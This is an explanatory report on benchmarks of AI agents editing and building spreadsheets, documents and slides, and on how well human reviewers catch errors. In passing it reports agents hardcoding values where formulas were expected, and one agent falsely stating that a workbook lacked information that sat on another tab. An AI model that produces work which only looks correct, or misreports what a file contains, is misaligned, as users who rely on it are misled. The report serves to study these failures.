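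Long chains of calculation make spreadsheet errors worse. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) scored formulas and values separately when agents built spreadsheet models from scratch. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 89% of the formula checks but only 64% of the value checks. A formula gets credit if it refers to the right cells, even when one of them holds a wrong value. The same agent scored 87 on summaries of company data, where errors don't carry into later calculations, and 70 on discounted cash flow valuations, where they do.

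Scores also fell on longer or harder tasks in two other benchmarks. Finch is a set of finance and accounting workflows drawn from messier business files. GPT 5.1 Pro passed 44.3% of the workflows with one or two tasks but only 23.5% of the longer ones. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), the predecessor of MBABench-2.0, gave workbooks a combined score out of 100 for accuracy, formulas and format. The highest agent scores were 92.4 on easy tasks and 72.6 on medium-hard ones.

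### Finding things in an existing workbook

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests whether models can answer a colleague's question about a file that somebody else made. Professionals in 13 fields wrote 70 requests, each with a complete workbook or data file. The requests are short and usually don't mention where to look. Garre, Mehta and Chen work at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers.

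The agent replies in text, and a grader checks the reply against a list of criteria, about eleven per task on average. The reply must meet all of them. In 39 of the 70 tasks, the right answer is a set of items, and the agent must give every item and nothing else.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 38.3% of attempts passing. Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 29.1%, and no other model setup got above 25%. Because there were only 70 tasks, Gemini's score has a standard error of up to 5.8 points, and the top models could easily rank differently on another set of tasks.

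The failed answers that Garre and colleagues describe would be hard for a user to catch. In one task, the agent had to list tenancies where a rent discount was ending or where the tenant or landlord could break the lease. Muse Spark 1.3 listed six of the nine. All six entries were correct, so a manager who checked each one would have found no mistakes. The missing three were on a separate tab of break clauses, and a filter hid one of them.

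In another task, GPT-6 Astra recommended two products that looked equally ready on the main status sheet, but only one was cleared. Clearance depended on who handled a pending certification. The agent stated that the workbook didn't identify that party, although another tab did. A third task was to find an electrical cabinet that appears only in a diagram pasted onto a sheet as a picture. Gemini 3.8 Flash named a plausible but incorrect cabinet from a table.

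Garre and colleagues ran the models in their own harness, so the results don't directly measure Claude for Excel or Copilot. But Claude for Excel also has to choose which sheets to read, so it seems likely to miss evidence in the same way whenever that evidence is on a sheet whose name doesn't suggest it is relevant.

### Changing an existing workbook

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests spreadsheet editing with 321 tasks, which involve completing financial models, filling in templates, repairing errors and drawing charts. Finance experts made most of the tasks by removing parts of a finished workbook or planting faults in it. The average file has about 12 sheets, and the average task requires changes to 594 cells.

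The edited workbook has to match the experts' version in every cell, including those the agent should have left alone, except for charts, which a second model grades against a checklist. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 34.89%, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 26.79%. Repairing planted errors was by far the hardest category, with the best model scoring 12%.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how many of the cells that needed changing came out right. On the financial modelling tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 got 89.69% of those cells right but completed 34% of the tasks. On a task of average size in this category, a 10% error rate would mean about 120 wrong cells, and the user wouldn't know which ones.

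The most common causes of failure were looking at too little of the workbook and changing the wrong cells. In one banking model, Claude Opus 4.6 relied on general knowledge of finance. It calculated book value per share as total equity divided by shares outstanding, the textbook definition, but its references didn't match the workbook's rows, and only 4.1% of the cells were correct. The formulas would look fine to a reader who knew the definition and didn't trace the references.

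### How much weight the percentages can bear

Pass rates of 16% and 38% don't measure how often an assistant will get a typical office request right, because these researchers were looking for tasks that would stretch the best systems. An office request might be to change a discount rate, which is a much smaller job than building a ten-year daily model. Garre and colleagues went furthest, with each author starting from a workflow in which AI models had already failed them. This helps to show what models can't do, but it makes the 38.3% a poor estimate of everyday performance.

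Strict grading also lowers the numbers, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Take a task with eleven criteria and a model that meets each one 92% of the time. If the criteria were independent of each other, the model would meet all eleven only 40% of the time, since 0.92 multiplied by itself eleven times is 0.40. A score like Gemini's is therefore compatible with answers that are right in most particulars. (Real criteria aren't independent. An agent that misses a whole tab fails several at once.)

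Partial credit can instead make an agent's work look better than it is. Vals AI, which gives partial credit for workbooks that agents build from scratch, scores Claude Fable 5.1 at 76.67% overall, nearly five times the best pass rate on MBABench-2.0 for broadly similar work. Poeltl and colleagues also calculate a partial-credit score, but warn that an agent could get about 50% by returning the input workbook unchanged. The strict figure is more relevant to someone who will act on the result, because a list with three tenancies missing is wrong even if the other six are right. The partial score may be more useful to someone who wants a first draft to rework. Fable 5.1 took about half an hour per task on the Vals benchmark, compared with at least five hours for an expert.

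A bigger gap is that MBABench-2.0 has no pass rate for people, so nobody can tell whether a working analyst would pass 90% of the tasks or 20%. Poeltl and colleagues rightly argue that the standard should follow from what the work requires, and that a human figure would depend on who the people were, how long they had and whether anyone reviewed their work first. The model solutions don't settle the question, because the experts wrote them to get the numbers right and didn't grade them on the other criteria.

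SpreadsheetBench 2 suggests that exact matching may be demanding even for professionals. Before release, two reviewers attempted each task without seeing the answer. Zhu and colleagues had to repair 96 of the 321 tasks they kept, and dropped about 80 others. Even after they settled the answers, their grading could mark down an equivalent solution written differently.

Chance also affects the results. MBABench-2.0 records one attempt per agent and task. GPT for Work, a company that sells an AI spreadsheet tool, reports in *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* that it reran eleven of its failed tasks ten times each. With Claude Opus 4.7, seven of the eleven succeeded at least half the time. The company has an interest in explaining away its failures, but the result is believable because language models can respond differently to the same request. A user who gets a good workbook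 from a prompt therefore can't assume that the same prompt will produce another.

Most of these benchmarks have some commercial connection. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Laude Institute supported MBABench-2.0. The results are not flattering to either company, so the funding does not appear to have biased them in the companies' favor, although the two companies' products received the most thorough testing. Some of the researchers who wrote the SpreadsheetBench 2 paper work at Shortcut AI, which sells a spreadsheet agent that competes with Claude for Excel, so they have a commercial interest in the paper's product comparison.

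### The same model in different products

MBABench-2.0 is the best evidence on how much the harness matters, because Poeltl and colleagues ran some models in several harnesses. They used the vendors' own apps, coding tools, the Anthropic and OpenAI add-ins for Excel, and a simple harness they built.

The same model's pass rate varied widely between products. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, had a much higher pass rate in Codex than in ChatGPT, and Fable 5.1's pass rate differed greatly between Claude Code and Claude for Excel. The share of fully correct answers varied far less between the commercial products. The choice of product therefore seems to have a large effect on whether other people can use the workbook, but little effect on whether its calculations are correct. Poeltl and colleagues couldn't see inside the commercial harnesses and don't say which part of them causes the differences.

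Claude for Excel matched Claude Cowork on answers, but its workbooks more often lacked names for key inputs, sources for assumptions and notes on difficult formulas. Reviewers rely on these, so its work is harder to check even when it is equally correct. Its one clear advantage was that it sometimes produced a leaner sheet by using Excel's built-in repeat calculation, where Claude's other products copied a calculation over dozens of rows.

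Yen and colleagues had found a more serious fault in the first MBABench test, where both Excel add-ins tended to hardcode correct values instead of writing formulas. In the later test, agents generally delivered working formulas, and the common complaint was about fixed dates and time horizons. The habit probably faded because the models improved, but this is not established, since the tasks and instructions also changed between the two tests.

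Zhu and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5, in four harnesses on 50 tasks and found a similar split between details and whole tasks. The share of correct cells varied by no more than about four percentage points, while the share of completed tasks ranged from 8.66% in two general coding tools to 15.45% in the researchers' own harness.

The researchers also had people try four spreadsheet products by hand on 30 of the tasks. Claude for Excel did best, with 15.4%, ahead of ChatGPT for Excel, GLM in Excel and Kimi Sheet. None of the four beat the leading models in the researchers' harness. The sample was very small, a third of it was error repair, and the comparison left out Shortcut's own product. The result therefore gives only slight reason to doubt that an add-in improves on the model inside it.

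### Where Copilot appears

| Benchmark | Source | Work tested | Best result | Office products included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBABench-2.0 | Poeltl and colleagues | Building models | 16% passed | Claude and ChatGPT add-ins |
| GDP.xlsx | Garre and colleagues | Answering questions | 38.3% passed | None |
| SpreadsheetBench 2 | Zhu and colleagues | Editing workbooks | 34.89% | Claude and ChatGPT add-ins, GLM in Excel, Kimi Sheet |
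| MBABench | Yen and colleagues | Building models | 72.6 out of 100 on medium-hard tasks | Claude and ChatGPT add-ins |
| Excel Modeling Benchmark | Vals AI | Building models | 76.67%, some of it partial credit | None |

Copilot does not appear in any row of the table. Its best-known score comes from an older and easier test, *SpreadsheetBench*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues. The test contains 912 questions from online Excel forums, most of which ask for a particular formula or a change to a table. Each question has about three versions of the spreadsheet with different data, and a solution must work on all of them. This guards against hardcoded values, since a typed answer that fits one version will usually fail on another.

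In September 2025, Microsoft reported that Agent Mode in Excel had answered 57.2% of the 912 questions correctly in the company's own testing. Futurum Group's *Is Microsoft 365 Copilot Agent Mode Ready to Rival Human Accuracy?* compared this with a human score of 71.3%. Microsoft's figure is now out of date because Copilot's models have changed several times since.

Other systems have also improved. By June 2026 the best score on the full 912 questions was 70.48%, about the same as human performance. GPT for Work reports 92.5% for its own product and 94.25% for the leader on SpreadsheetBench's public leaderboard. Neither score is for Copilot, and both are so far above 70.48% that they probably come from a different selection of questions.

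Claude and Copilot appear together in one table, which Shortcut (2025) published in October 2025 to advertise its own first place. Shortcut scored 59.25%, Copilot's Agent Mode 57.2% and Claude's file-creation feature, running Opus 4.1, 42.9%. The Copilot and Claude scores don't establish that Copilot is better at spreadsheets. The leaderboard marked both scores "unverified", meaning that the benchmark's own team hadn't run the tests, and the table predates both Claude for Excel and the option to run Claude in Copilot's Excel agent.

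A useful test would run the same Claude model in Copilot and in Anthropic's add-in, on the same workbooks, with several attempts at each task. Poeltl and colleagues have shown that this is practical by automating the add-ins in the web version of Excel, where Copilot also runs. If their finding about commercial harnesses extends to Copilot, the two products would give correct answers about equally often and differ mainly in how easy their workbooks are to check and reuse. This is a guess, because Copilot's workbook blueprint and built-in tests could also affect accuracy.

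## Simulations of repeated editing in documents and slides

A contract or a budget usually goes through many rounds of editing, and an error from one round stays in the file for the next. The spreadsheet benchmarks graded one task at a time, so they don't measure how errors build up. In April 2026, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville published *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, which measures this with a simulation called DELEGATE-52. They had 19 language models edit files from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average.

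### An edit and its reversal

To measure damage, researchers need to know what a file should look like after each edit. Experts would need a long time to write the correct version for every step, so Laban and colleagues paired each edit with a second instruction that reverses it. A perfect editor that followed both would return the original file, so any difference is damage.

One of the files is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model receives the ledger with an instruction to split it into one file for each category of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it receives those files with an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order. If a $40 payment disappears during the split, the merge can't restore it, because the model no longer has the original. The ledger has ten such pairs of instructions, including one that converts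 the amounts to euros and back.

After each round trip, a program compares the returned file with the original and calculates a reconstruction score. For a score after *k* interactions, the formula is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ₍k/2₎)

where *s* is the original file, ŝ₍k/2₎ is the file after *k*/2 round trips, and *sim* is a similarity measure between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%). Laban and colleagues wrote a different measure for each domain. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kg instead doesn't.

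A 25% loss can include text that is still there but wrong, as well as text that was deleted. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly introduced errors into text they kept, which are probably harder for a reader to notice.

The score can also miss mistakes. If a model files a train ticket under "food" but copies the entry correctly, the merge puts the entry back where it was and the score is perfect. A model that ignored both instructions would also score 100%, although Laban and colleagues checked that the models were attempting the edits.

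### Results over 20 interactions

A full run has ten round trips, or 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9% at the end, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. The average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Laban and colleagues count a model as ready for a domain if it scores at least 98% at the end. Most models managed this only in Python programming, and Gemini 3.1 Pro managed it in 11 of the 52 domains.

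Longer files were damaged more. GPT-5.4 finished at 91.4% on files of 1,000 tokens and at 59.9% on files of 10,000. (A token is the unit of text a model reads, roughly three-quarters of an English word.) Edits that reorganised whole files, such as splitting or merging them, also did more damage than local changes.

Irrelevant documents made the losses worse. The Hack Club ledger, for example, came with the organisation's expense policy and other documents that the model didn't need. When Laban and colleagues left such documents out, GPT-5.4's final score rose from 71.5% to 77.8%. The gain was only 0.4 points after two interactions, so a short test would have missed most of the effect. An assistant that searches a company's whole file store is likely to pick up many irrelevant documents.

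In the main test, the models had no tools and had to write out every changed file in full, including the parts that should stay the same. Laban and colleagues then gave four GPT models a simple harness for reading files, writing files and running code. All four scored lower with it, by about six points on average, and GPT-5.4 fell to 68.3%.

The software developer Simon Willison questioned this result in *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News thread about the paper. He argued that reading a file and then writing it back is "just round-tripping with an extra step", while a tool that replaces a single passage would leave the rest of the file unchanged. The figures on tool use partly support him. GPT-5.4 could have written code to make targeted changes, but about half the time it wrote out the files directly.

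### Why the losses slow down

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.2% after the first round trip, a loss of 5.8%. If it had lost 5.8% of its remaining score on every later round trip, it would have scored about 55% after ten (0.942¹⁰), but it scored 73.1%.

| Interactions | Score at a constant rate of loss | Measured score | Runs with at least one critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.2% | 94.2% | 13.7% |
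| 6 | 83.6% | 86.8% | 27.0% |
| 10 | 74.2% | 79.5% | 40.4% |
| 14 | 65.8% | 76.3% | 46.4% |
| 20 | 55.0% | 73.1% | 49.7% |

A critical failure is a round trip that loses at least 10 points. Such failures account for 86% of Opus 4.6's total loss, but about half of its runs never had one. If every round trip had carried the same 13.7% risk, about 77% of the runs would have had at least one by the end. Some combinations of file and edit must therefore be much more likely to cause critical failures than others.

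The average score falls more slowly when some files are more prone to loss than others. Suppose half of the files never lose anything and the other half lose 11.6% on every round trip. The average score after the first round trip is still 94.2%, but after ten it is about 65%, compared with 55% if all files lost content at the same rate. Repetition probably explains some of the remaining gap. Most files had fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so their later rounds repeated some earlier edits.

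The average poorly predicts the result for any single file. Opus 4.6 lost 27 points on average, about 23 of them to critical failures. Runs with a critical failure lost roughly 47 points each to such failures. A user would therefore probably end up with either a nearly intact file or a badly damaged one.

Getting through the first round trip without a critical failure is only limited reassurance, because about 42% of the runs that did so had one later. Losses also continue after 20 interactions. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions for four GPT models, even the best of them, GPT-5.4, fell below 60%.

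### How far this applies to office products

In May 2026, the researchers responded to the discussion with a Microsoft Research blog post, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They called DELEGATE-52 a stress test and said their harness did not represent production systems, which can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools. They stood by the results and put the loss for strong models at roughly 19–34%, which matches the range for the five best models in the paper. Microsoft sells a production system of this kind, but the post includes no measurements of one.

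The most important difference between the simulation and Copilot is how an edit reaches the file. The files in DELEGATE-52 are plain text, and the models often retyped them. Copilot's Excel agent writes code that changes particular cells and leaves the others alone. If someone asked it to split the Hack Club ledger by category, it could write code to copy the rows without changing the amounts. The losses in Excel should be much smaller, as long as the agent works this way. Editing in Word is closer to the simulation, because a model that rewrites a paragraph has to reproduce the parts that should stay the same.

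The simulation also has no user. A person who noticed the missing payment after the third edit could restore it before the fourth. The results are therefore too pessimistic for people who check each edit, but not for people who hand over a file and come back at the end. On the other hand, the test used short files and complete instructions, and real office work often has neither.

The tested models are also out of date. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released successors, and nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for them. Newer models would probably do better, since GPT-4o scored 14.7% and GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months later, scored 71.5%.

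### Editing slides

Tests on real PowerPoint files avoid the plain-text problem, but they cover only one request at a time. In *SLIDEFORGE*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how existing agents often break a slide's layout, split up shapes that belong together or turn editable content into a picture. Like a hardcoded value in a spreadsheet, a chart that has become a picture can look right at first, but nobody can update its data later.

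*PPTArena* (2025), an earlier benchmark, covers more than 1,300 edits to 100 real presentations, but it relies on AI models to judge the results. *EditPPT* (Kim, Jung and Choo, 2026) introduced DeckEdit-Bench, a smaller test with 183 requests for 28 presentations, which judges the results mostly by fixed rules. On every slide that a request covers, the researchers marked which shapes must change, which may change and which must not.

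Even a simple request, such as changing the body font on every slide, can require judgement. The agent has to tell body text from titles, though a presentation may store both as ordinary text boxes. It is unclear whether a footnote counts as body text, so the agent may change the footnote's font without penalty, but not its size or wording.

Kim and colleagues tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, using Claude Sonnet 5 and Anthropic's instructions for editing PowerPoint files. Claude Code followed the request at least partly on 97.8% of the slides it was supposed to change, but only 73.8% of the tasks succeeded, because a task fails if even one slide is wrong or damaged. The success rate fell to 56.2% for presentations of more than 30 slides.

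Claude rarely edited slides that it should have left alone, and most of its unauthorised changes were on slides that it was right to edit. On 6.1% of the slides where it changed at least one of the intended shapes, it also changed something it shouldn't have, which is about two slides in a request that covers 30. The rate was 15.3% with the smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, so the choice of model matters for preserving other content as well as for the edit itself.

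The harness also affects the damage rate. Kim and colleagues ran Sonnet 5 in their system, EditPPT, which first identifies the shapes to change and then allows the model only 37 predefined tools. It compares each slide before and after an edit and can undo a bad attempt. The damage rate fell to 2.4%, while the share of successful tasks was almost the same, at 74.3%. With these extra steps, each task took about three times as long and cost more than twice as much.

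In another experiment, with GPT-6 Luna, the researchers replaced EditPPT's specialised agents with a single agent that had access to every tool. The number of slides edited by mistake rose from 9 to 98, mostly on requests that applied only to slides meeting some condition. The researchers designed both the test and the winning system, so the results may favour EditPPT. They also didn't test Claude for PowerPoint or Copilot, which is a larger limitation.

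The scoring rules can't detect text that overflows its box or overlaps another object. In a separate audit of 3,149 slides that EditPPT had edited with GPT-6 models, 116 (3.7%) had a new visible defect. Two people reviewed 88 of these, and at least one of them confirmed a defect on 72. An agent can therefore make the right change and still leave a slide unfit to present, although this seems uncommon.

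### Editing Word documents

Two tests from November 2026, by researchers at Microsoft and two universities, cover Word. The first, *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026), takes real documents from the web and resets one object in each, such as a paragraph or a table, to default formatting. The agent has to restore the original formatting. Some instructions list every change, and others name a similar object to copy. The hardest name only the object to fix, so the agent has to work out the right format from the rest of the document.

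Across 280 objects and all three kinds of instruction, the results were:

| Model and harness | Object fully restored | Everything else intact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 60.2% | 90.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 43.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 41.5% | 62.7% |
| GLM 5.2 in Claude Code | 36.0% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 32.3% | 55.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 in Kimi CLI | 31.5% | 85.1% |

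Ding and colleagues scored the two columns separately, but their totals imply that Opus 4.6 restored the object and left everything else intact on between 51% and 60% of the tasks. The common kinds of damage were changes to the text, formatting that spread to unrelated objects, and changes to the document's structure.

All three models in Claude Code left the rest of the document intact about 90% of the time, even though GLM 5.2 was much worse than Opus 4.6 at the edit itself. The two GPT models in Codex did so 56% and 63% of the time. This suggests that the harness has a large effect on whether the rest of the document is preserved. The evidence is not conclusive because Ding and colleagues didn't run the GPT models in Claude Code, and some of the failures may have been runs that produced no usable file.

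One cause of failure affects only tools that edit the file from outside Word. A Word document is a compressed bundle of XML files, which are text files with formatting codes. Some agents unpacked the bundle, edited the XML and packed it again. A small mistake in doing this can make Word reject the document or silently ignore the change. Copilot and Claude for Word edit the document while it is open in Word, so they should avoid this fault.

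The formatting tasks were hard for people too. Nine annotators fully restored 42.5% of the objects, compared with 60.2% for Opus 4.6. The annotators usually made each change correctly but missed some of the changes needed. Ding and colleagues don't report how often the annotators damaged something else, so it is unclear whether the agents damage the rest of a document more often than people do.

In *WordEval*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a newer Claude model and found fewer stray changes. Their 642 tasks range from making a word bold to inserting a chart, and an edit passes only if it uses the real Word feature. An agent fails if it types bullet characters instead of creating a list, because Word won't treat the result as a list when someone adds or moves an item.

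Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 87.1% of the tasks, while three people passed 82.8% on average and GPT-5.6 in Codex passed 66.7%. Claude Code's advantage over the people came mainly from requests that combined several edits, where it passed 84.4% and they passed 69.4%.

Of the 59 documents that Opus 5 got wrong, only four failed mainly because a change was in the wrong place, and one because of a change that nobody requested. These five make up 0.8% of all tasks. More often, the object was there but had the wrong setting or was not built the way Word would have built it.

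The 0.8% figure probably understates the risk in a long contract, because Park and colleagues used artificial documents that contained little beyond what each edit required and checked only selected properties of the surrounding content. Ding and colleagues used real documents and a stricter check, but they tested an older model, so their figure of about 9% for Opus 4.6 may be too high for current models.

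Neither test covers a series of edits. If Opus 4.6 had a 90.6% chance of leaving the rest of a document intact on each edit, only 37% of documents would go through ten edits without unintended damage. Failures in DELEGATE-52 tend to cluster in particular files, which suggests that the real share would be higher. Nobody seems to have tested repeated edits on real Word documents.

### Edits that don't go far enough

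An assistant can also change too little, as with the memo that still advised against buying after its discount rate changed. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests for this problem in scientific manuscripts by changing one fact and checking whether AI editors update the other claims that depend on it. In the hard cases, where the connection was implicit or the claim was freely worded, the best of five systems missed roughly 30% of the necessary updates and the worst missed about 85%.

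Instructions that prevent one of these failures can cause the other. Telling the assistant to change only the rate leaves the outdated advice in place, but asking it to update everything affected lets it rewrite other passages, and it may get some of them wrong.

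## Experiments on finding errors: people, built-in checks and second models

Someone who reviews an office file has to find errors that produce no warning, such as a typed number where a formula should be or a tenancy missing from a list. For more than thirty years, researchers have measured how well people do this, usually by giving them a spreadsheet with known errors and counting how many they find. On average, people find about 60% of the errors. Tests of AI reviewers are newer, and the results depend heavily on how much the reviewer is told about what a correct file looks like.

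### How many errors people find

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected much of this research. His 2016 paper, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, gives the 60% figure, which averages nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. It also reports that people who build spreadsheets in the laboratory make an error in 3.9% of cells. People are therefore much better at filling in cells correctly than at noticing errors in them. Inspectors, most of them from commercial auditing firms, spent several days on each of 85 working spreadsheets and found errors in 94% of them.

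In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had sixty students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. The groups found no new errors when they met. They only pooled what their members had already found, and one group lost an error that a member had spotted. Two colleagues who check a file separately and then compare their lists should therefore get most of the benefit of a joint review. The students were also overconfident when they worked alone.

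The evidence conflicts on whether expertise helps people find more errors in spreadsheets. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) gave a workbook with 42 planted errors to 13 professionals, mostly accountants, and 34 accounting and finance students. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors and the students 58%. In an earlier experiment by Galletta and colleagues, experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than novices but found no more errors. Bishop and McDaid suggest this may be because Galletta's participants rated their own expertise.

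Even in the newer experiment, a smaller share of professionals (38%) than students (58%) corrected one formula. It tested whether expenses exceeded 7,000, although instructions on the sheet gave the limit as 70,000. Nearly every professional looked at the cell exactly twice. Bishop and McDaid think the professionals may have understood the logic at once and not read the number carefully.

Another cell used the wrong figure from a different sheet. 38% of the professionals corrected this error, while 46% noticed it but replaced it with a different error.

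Reviewers need enough time because they can't catch an error in a cell they never look at. Bishop and McDaid recorded every cell that participants selected and found that coverage accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many errors they corrected. Software companies, which have inspected code in teams since the 1970s, found that inspectors should read no more than about 100 lines an hour and stop after about an hour, because detection drops sharply beyond those limits. At 100 formulas an hour, 600 separate formulas would take six one-hour sessions. Reviewers can save time where one formula repeats across a row. Panko found that detailed inspection of spreadsheets is rare, and that a single inspector usually covers too much too quickly.

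Pressure probably makes people worse at finding errors. Panko cites figures from human-error research in which skilled people doing work that requires judgement make about five times as many errors under moderately high stress as under the best conditions. Those figures cover making errors rather than finding them, and none of the spreadsheet experiments described here varied the deadline between groups.

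The kind of error also affects how likely people are to find it. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) used 97 errors that students had made by accident while building an income forecast. Other students found 56% of them. They found 69% of slips, such as mistyped entries, but only 48% of planning errors, in which the builder had the wrong calculation in mind from the start. A wrong calculation may leave nothing odd on the sheet if it is entered correctly.

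Planning errors made up 84% of all errors in that experiment. The strongest AI agents make similar errors. Most of their wrong answers on MBABench-2.0 came from misread instructions or poor judgement. A reviewer of their work will therefore mostly face the kind of error people find hardest to spot.

### Reviewing work that an AI produced

In the experiments above, people knew their job was to look for errors. Someone who asks an assistant for a forecast usually wants to use it, and may accept it without much checking. Researchers call it over-reliance when a user accepts output that is wrong.

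In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI-written analyses of a television maker's sales data. Each analysis came with a plain-English account of its method and results, and a highlighted note saying that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants earned $8, with a $6 bonus for the three who did best. Even so, they caught none of the flaws consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision.

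Noticing many of these flaws required no technical knowledge. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. Most people overlooked that an explanation of sudden peaks in sales left out holidays, an obvious factor for a marketer. In general, participants criticised what the analysis contained and rarely asked what was missing.

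Virk and Liu then tried two changes on 18 other professionals. Setting out the method in separate steps helped people find the pricing flaw, and eight of nine now caught it. When each step also included two alternative methods, only four of nine caught it, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracting. But the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws on four of the eight tasks. The groups are too small to show which layout is better. The failures in the first survey are more convincing, because its participants had been warned and had a financial reason to look for flaws.

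*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tests step-by-step review in Excel itself, using PISTA, an add-in the researchers built. Whenever PISTA's agent changes data or logic, it pauses, shows the formula, explains the step and lets the user correct just that step. Sixteen people, most of them graduate students, did one task with PISTA and another with a stripped-down version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

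Sessions with PISTA uncovered an average of 2.12 issues, compared with 1.75 with the plain agent (34 and 28 in total), and PISTA itself flagged some of them. Participants completed about half of the requirements either way (53% with PISTA and 50% without). After using PISTA, they could explain in more detail what the agent had done, which should help if someone questions the figures later, but there is little sign that their workbooks were more correct.

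Participants also trusted PISTA more, and one said that because of this they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". This is only one person's comment, but it illustrates how a review feature could lead people to review less. Copilot's visible reasoning and plan mode carry the same risk. Sabouri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled users.

Explanations seem to help when they make checking easier. Sabouri and colleagues describe research in which over-reliance fell when explanations made answers easier to verify, and people accepted the AI's output when checking took more effort than it seemed worth. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that some explanations can increase over-reliance, while explanations of what the model is unsure about may reduce it. By this reasoning, a citation that takes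 the reader straight to the spreadsheet cell behind a figure should be more useful than a paragraph defending the figure. However, none of these experiments tested cell citations, and a citation can't lead the reader to a row that the assistant left out.

People adjust to errors they notice. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI that drew diagrams and got 10%, 30% or 50% of them wrong. People who saw more errors used it less. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Wrong formulas, unlike wrong diagrams, often go unnoticed, so a user could trust an assistant for months without seeing its errors.

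Most people know in principle that they should check AI output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,503 Americans, found high awareness of AI errors, and many respondents said they compared answers with other online sources. This is a sensible way to check a historical date, but it doesn't help with a company's own lease register, because there is no other version online to compare it with.

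### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose an assistant changes 600 cells in a workbook and gets three of them (0.5%) wrong. A reviewer who has a 60% chance of finding each error will find all three only 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216) and will miss an average of 1.2.

If a second, equally good reviewer works separately and the two reviewers' misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Each error then has an 84% chance of being found, and the chance of finding all three rises to 59%.

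Real reviewers tend to miss the same things. Suppose a reviewer has a 90% chance of finding an easy error and a 30% chance of finding a hard one, and any error is equally likely to be easy or hard. One reviewer finds 60% of errors on average. Two reviewers together find 99% of the easy errors but only 51% of the hard ones, an average of 75%.

| Reviewers | Unrelated misses: average found | Unrelated misses: all three found | Easy and hard errors: average found | Easy and hard errors: all three found |
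|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 22% | 60% | 22% |
| Two | 84% | 59% | 75% | 42% |
| Three | 94% | 82% | 83% | 57% |

In the extreme case, where every later reviewer misses exactly the errors the first one missed, adding reviewers leaves the chance of finding all three errors at 22%.

Panko's 1999 results look more like the right-hand side of the table. If his students' misses had been unrelated, groups of three would have found about 95% of the errors (1 − 0.37³), but they found 83%. Bishop and McDaid pooled the results of every possible trio of their students and got 81%, where unrelated misses would have given 93%. A second reviewer is still worth having, but the benefit is smaller than the simple multiplication suggests, and the errors that remain are disproportionately the hard ones.

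The example's 0.5% error rate is low compared with the 3.9% that people average in the laboratory. At 3.9%, 600 cells would contain about 23 errors, and a lone reviewer would have practically no chance of finding them all. However, an AI's errors may not be scattered at random. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) points out that AI may reduce slips such as mistyped syntax while creating systematic errors that it repeats. If a wrong formula is copied across 36 months, a reviewer who spots it in any month can correct all 36 cells.

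Adding a different kind of reviewer should help more than adding a similar one. For example, an accountant and a property manager would probably find different faults in a rent schedule. This is the main argument for adding software or a second AI model to a human review.

### Checks built into the workbook

Excel has long had an error checker that flags suspicious cells, and other companies sell more elaborate ones. In an experiment by Warren Anderson that Aurigemma and Panko describe, 65 people found 37% of the planted errors in a spreadsheet, and 11 checking tools found 27% on average. The tools caught a number stored as text 82% of the time, compared with 15% for people, but people were better at noticing that a sum covered too many cells (57% against 9%).

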